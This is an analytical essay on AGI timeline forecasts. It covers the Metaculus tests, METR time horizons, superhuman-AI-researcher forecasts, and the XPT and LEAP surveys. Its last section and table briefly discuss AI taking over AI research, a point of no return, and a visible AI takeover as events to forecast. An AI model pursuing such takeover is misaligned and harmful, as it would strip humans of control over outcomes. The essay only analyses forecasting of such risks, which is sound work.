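Critics say the four tests leave out important abilities. 80,000 Hours, which also objects to the robot task, says the list omits novel scientific insight and "long-horizon agency", the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of steps. A forum critic adds that none of the tests requires a system to remember things for long or act coherently for weeks. On this view, a system could pass all four and still be unable to replace an office manager or a plumber. Assembling the model car is a long job, but the system can follow printed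 instructions and doesn't have to plan the steps itself.

Another critic points out that none of the conditions involves AI research. A defender of the question replied that the tests stand for human-level ability at nearly every kind of work, including AI research. That may have been the intention, but a system can pass without doing any research.

### The missing abilities in late 2026

The critics feared that a system would pass the tests without these abilities. No system has passed yet, and AI systems already have some of the abilities.

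AI produced new ideas first in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would achieve something like the Millennium Prize result was about 2054. Todd, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours objection, had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly because there seemed to be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

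Mathematics suits AI training because computers can check proofs, so developers can train models on millions of automatically marked attempts. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI now has some of the scientific ability that 80,000 Hours found missing from the list, but it is still poor at deciding what is worth studying.

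Progress on long tasks is easier to put a number on. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. On METR's original plot it doubled every four months, as Newsroom America reports. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially. Todd notes that the horizon at 80 percent success reached three hours in April 2026. If that figure also doubled every four months, it would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, after

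$$4 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{160}{3}\right) \approx 23 \text{ months},$$

which would be around March 2028.

There are good reasons not to take that date too literally. A model may finish in a few hours what takes a person weeks, so a long time horizon doesn't show that the model can remember what happened last week. The doublings also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend therefore overstates early progress more than recent progress.

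Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the time horizons at an 80 percent success rate implied by benchmarks with those implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizon is 33 times the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one from Google's. If these figures are roughly right, AI that can do work lasting weeks is further off than METR's trend suggests.

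The critics are still right that passing the tests wouldn't prove a system can do a month's work, but this matters less in practice than it once did. If no system passes the conversation and model-car tests until 2030, the first to do so will probably be far better at long tasks and research than the question requires. Someone who uses the date to predict those abilities is therefore more likely to expect them too late than too early.

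### Superhuman AI researchers in 2027

AI research is probably the most important omission, because AI that improves AI could make everything else happen sooner. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, directly forecasts when AI will reach this ability. Its milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

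In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their separate methods for dating the superhuman researcher produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the evidence that influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,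 There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

The Metaculus median of April 2030 and the 2027 forecast are for different events, so they don't necessarily conflict. An AI researcher, unlike the system in the Metaculus question, doesn't need hands or need to pass for human. A company could also use one privately for months before describing it publicly, as the Metaculus question requires. The 2027 forecast also leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which Metaculus forecasters have to allow for.

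Some made-up numbers show how one person could hold both views. Say there is a 55 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If it arrives, there is a 70 percent chance that a system will have met the Metaculus conditions by April 2030, and if it doesn't, the chance is 25 percent. The total is

$$0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.25 \approx 0.50,$$

so this person's median for the Metaculus question is April 2030.

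The most important number is the 70 percent, which leaves a 30 percent chance that more than two years of superhuman AI research wouldn't lead to a public system that can build the car and hold the conversation. Slow progress in robot hardware, a government-imposed pause, or a lack of interest in running the tests could each cause this. Someone who thinks AI researchers would solve the robotics problems in months might say 90 percent instead, which would raise the total to 61 percent and move the median earlier than April 2030.

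### How high superforecasters thought the bar was

A 2022 tournament gives some idea of how far apart a pass and a transformed economy might be. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. One of its questions used a list much like Barnett's.

The XPT definition differs from Metaculus's, although 80,000 Hours describes them as the same. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the text of the XPT definition, which includes the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the questions across many fields and the APPS programming problems. In place of the model car, it has a task much like the *Montezuma's Revenge* one on the weak AGI list. Hadshar therefore ranks the XPT definition between the two Metaculus ones in difficulty.

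The superforecasters' median date for this list was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for Barnett's harder list was 2040. So the superforecasters expected AI to pass an easier test twenty years later than Metaculus users expected it to pass a harder one. Treating the two definitions as identical makes this disagreement look smaller than it was.

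In a survey over the following months, the institute asked about larger changes. The median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or bring about a comparably profound change. The median was 3.8 percent for transformative growth, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 percent. The experts' answers were 25 and 16 percent, respectively.

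A median of 2060 implies at least a 50 percent chance that some system passes the list by 2070. Assume that AI able to replace all labour could also pass it. Then, taking the medians at face value, the chance of full replacement by 2070 in a world where the list has fallen is at most

$$\frac{0.13}{0.50} = 0.26.$$

The superforecasters seem to have thought that a system could pass the tests and leave most of the economy waiting for decades.

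That comparison is rough. About 33 superforecasters estimated when the list would be met, but 78 answered the survey. In the tournament they worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate, and the survey had neither. ChatGPT also came out during the survey, though this should have raised the survey's figures, not lowered them.

The superforecasters' answers weren't consistent either. About 26 percent of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Their median chance of 15 percent growth was 3.8 percent by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100, which would be contradictory if one person gave both answers. Question wording can evidently change these answers a lot, so the gap between 50 and 13 percent supports the idea that the list is a lower bar but doesn't show how much lower.

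The forecast dates have proved unreliable. Todd found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026.

### A newer panel with a stricter definition

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers Wave 8, from April and May 2026. In it, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

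- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

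The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent of cases in which the panel never agrees, so it is not directly comparable with the Metaculus date. The median that includes those cases is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 0.50/0.80 = 62.5 percent. This is halfway between the chances given for 2050 and 2065, so the comparable median is about 2057.

In March 2026 the Metaculus median was September 2032, about 25 years earlier, even though LEAP's system needs no robot. The word "every" must be part of the reason, since one occupation that is hard to automate could delay LEAP's date, just as the model car delays Barnett's. The rest is probably because the panel expects slower progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.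 A panel that underestimates progress over eight months may well underestimate it over decades, so 2050 is weak evidence that AI able to do all office work is that far away.

### Do forecasters follow the written conditions?

All these comparisons assume that Metaculus users forecast the four tests. One forum critic calls both AGI questions "just bad questions", partly because nobody can tell whether people are forecasting the criteria or their own idea of AGI.

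Some of the evidence concerns only the weak AGI question. Another commenter thought that question's forecast date was far too early to come from anyone who had read the rules, because the rules limit how many SAT exams can be in the training data. Current models have very likely exceeded that limit, and developers are unlikely to disclose the details. This is a good argument about the weak question, although a careful forecaster might expect the administrators to apply the rule leniently.

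The best-known reply also dates from before Barnett's question opened. A commenter who was helping to draft the question guessed that most Metaculus users were used to noticing how a question's wording departs from its intent. In a separate discussion of a forecast quoted in a report, someone else, also guessing about forecasters' habits, expected them to give "quite a bit of weight" to the exact conditions and therefore objected to calling the result an AGI forecast.

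The four-year gap between the medians for Barnett's replacement Turing test and the general AI question is slight evidence that forecasters were not all just forecasting "AGI". If they had been, the dates should have been closer together. However, far fewer people answered the replacement question, and they may have been more optimistic.

Forecasters who ignore the question's text could shift the published date even if they are a minority. Suppose 100 equally weighted forecasters each give one date, and the 30 who never read the conditions all give dates before the overall median. Only 20 of the 50 forecasts before that median then come from the 70 careful readers. The published date is therefore at about the 29th percentile of the careful forecasts, and the careful readers' own median is later. Ignoring the text could also make the published date too late, because someone who takes AGI to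 mean a machine that can do every job will give a date that is too late for these four tests.

Metaculus's scoring gives forecasters a reason to read a question's wording. That incentive is weaker for this question than for one about next month's election, because forecasters have to wait years for a score.

### Better questions for each purpose

The obvious remedy is to forecast the event one cares about, but such questions are hard to write well. One forum critic cites a Metaculus question about an AI that can build a programming system that can itself write a speech recogniser from scratch. The question's author had self-improving AI in mind, but commenters argued that existing models already met the condition because they could download standard data and train a standard network.

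Time horizons can be measured today, but nobody knows which value to wait for. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had used time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding, concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A "superhuman AI researcher" is closer to what people worry about, but whether an AI qualifies depends on what a company would prefer to do, and no company will fire its whole research staff to test that preference.

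Surveys can also ask about the consequences. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how faster AI research would affect society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later LEAP wave on AI research and the companies doing it. Eighteen people are too few to settle much, but when a larger panel's opinions decide a question's outcome, respondents may confuse what they believe with what they expect the panel to say. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after a critic found an error in its framing of a question of this type.

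Economic growth is easier to verify. The XPT wording compares output with the highest earlier year, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. But growth can lag far behind AI's abilities. Todd describes AI's mathematical results but notes in the same article that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

Loss of human control is the hardest case. Mowshowitz distinguishes between AI taking over AI research, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), and a visible takeover. A forecaster who means one of these but quotes a date for another could be off by years. The defender of Barnett's list also warned that if the question can't resolve until an AI can do top-level AI research, the point of no return may have passed by then. There might be nobody able to score the forecast or act on it. Forecasters therefore need to ask about an earlier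 warning sign, and accept that it may come too late or be a false alarm.

| Purpose | Better-suited question | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job automation | When will most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work? | Forecasting Research Institute | Panel opinion settles it, and one lagging occupation can delay it |
| AI research | When would a company rather lose all its human researchers than its AI? | Lifland and colleagues | Nobody can observe the choice, and companies keep the best evidence private |
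| Economic growth | When will world output first exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent in a year? | Hadshar | Growth may come long after the abilities that cause it |
| Loss of human control | When will AI take over AI research, with people no longer involved in practice? | Mowshowitz | It is only a warning sign, and by the time anyone confirms it, it may be too late to act |
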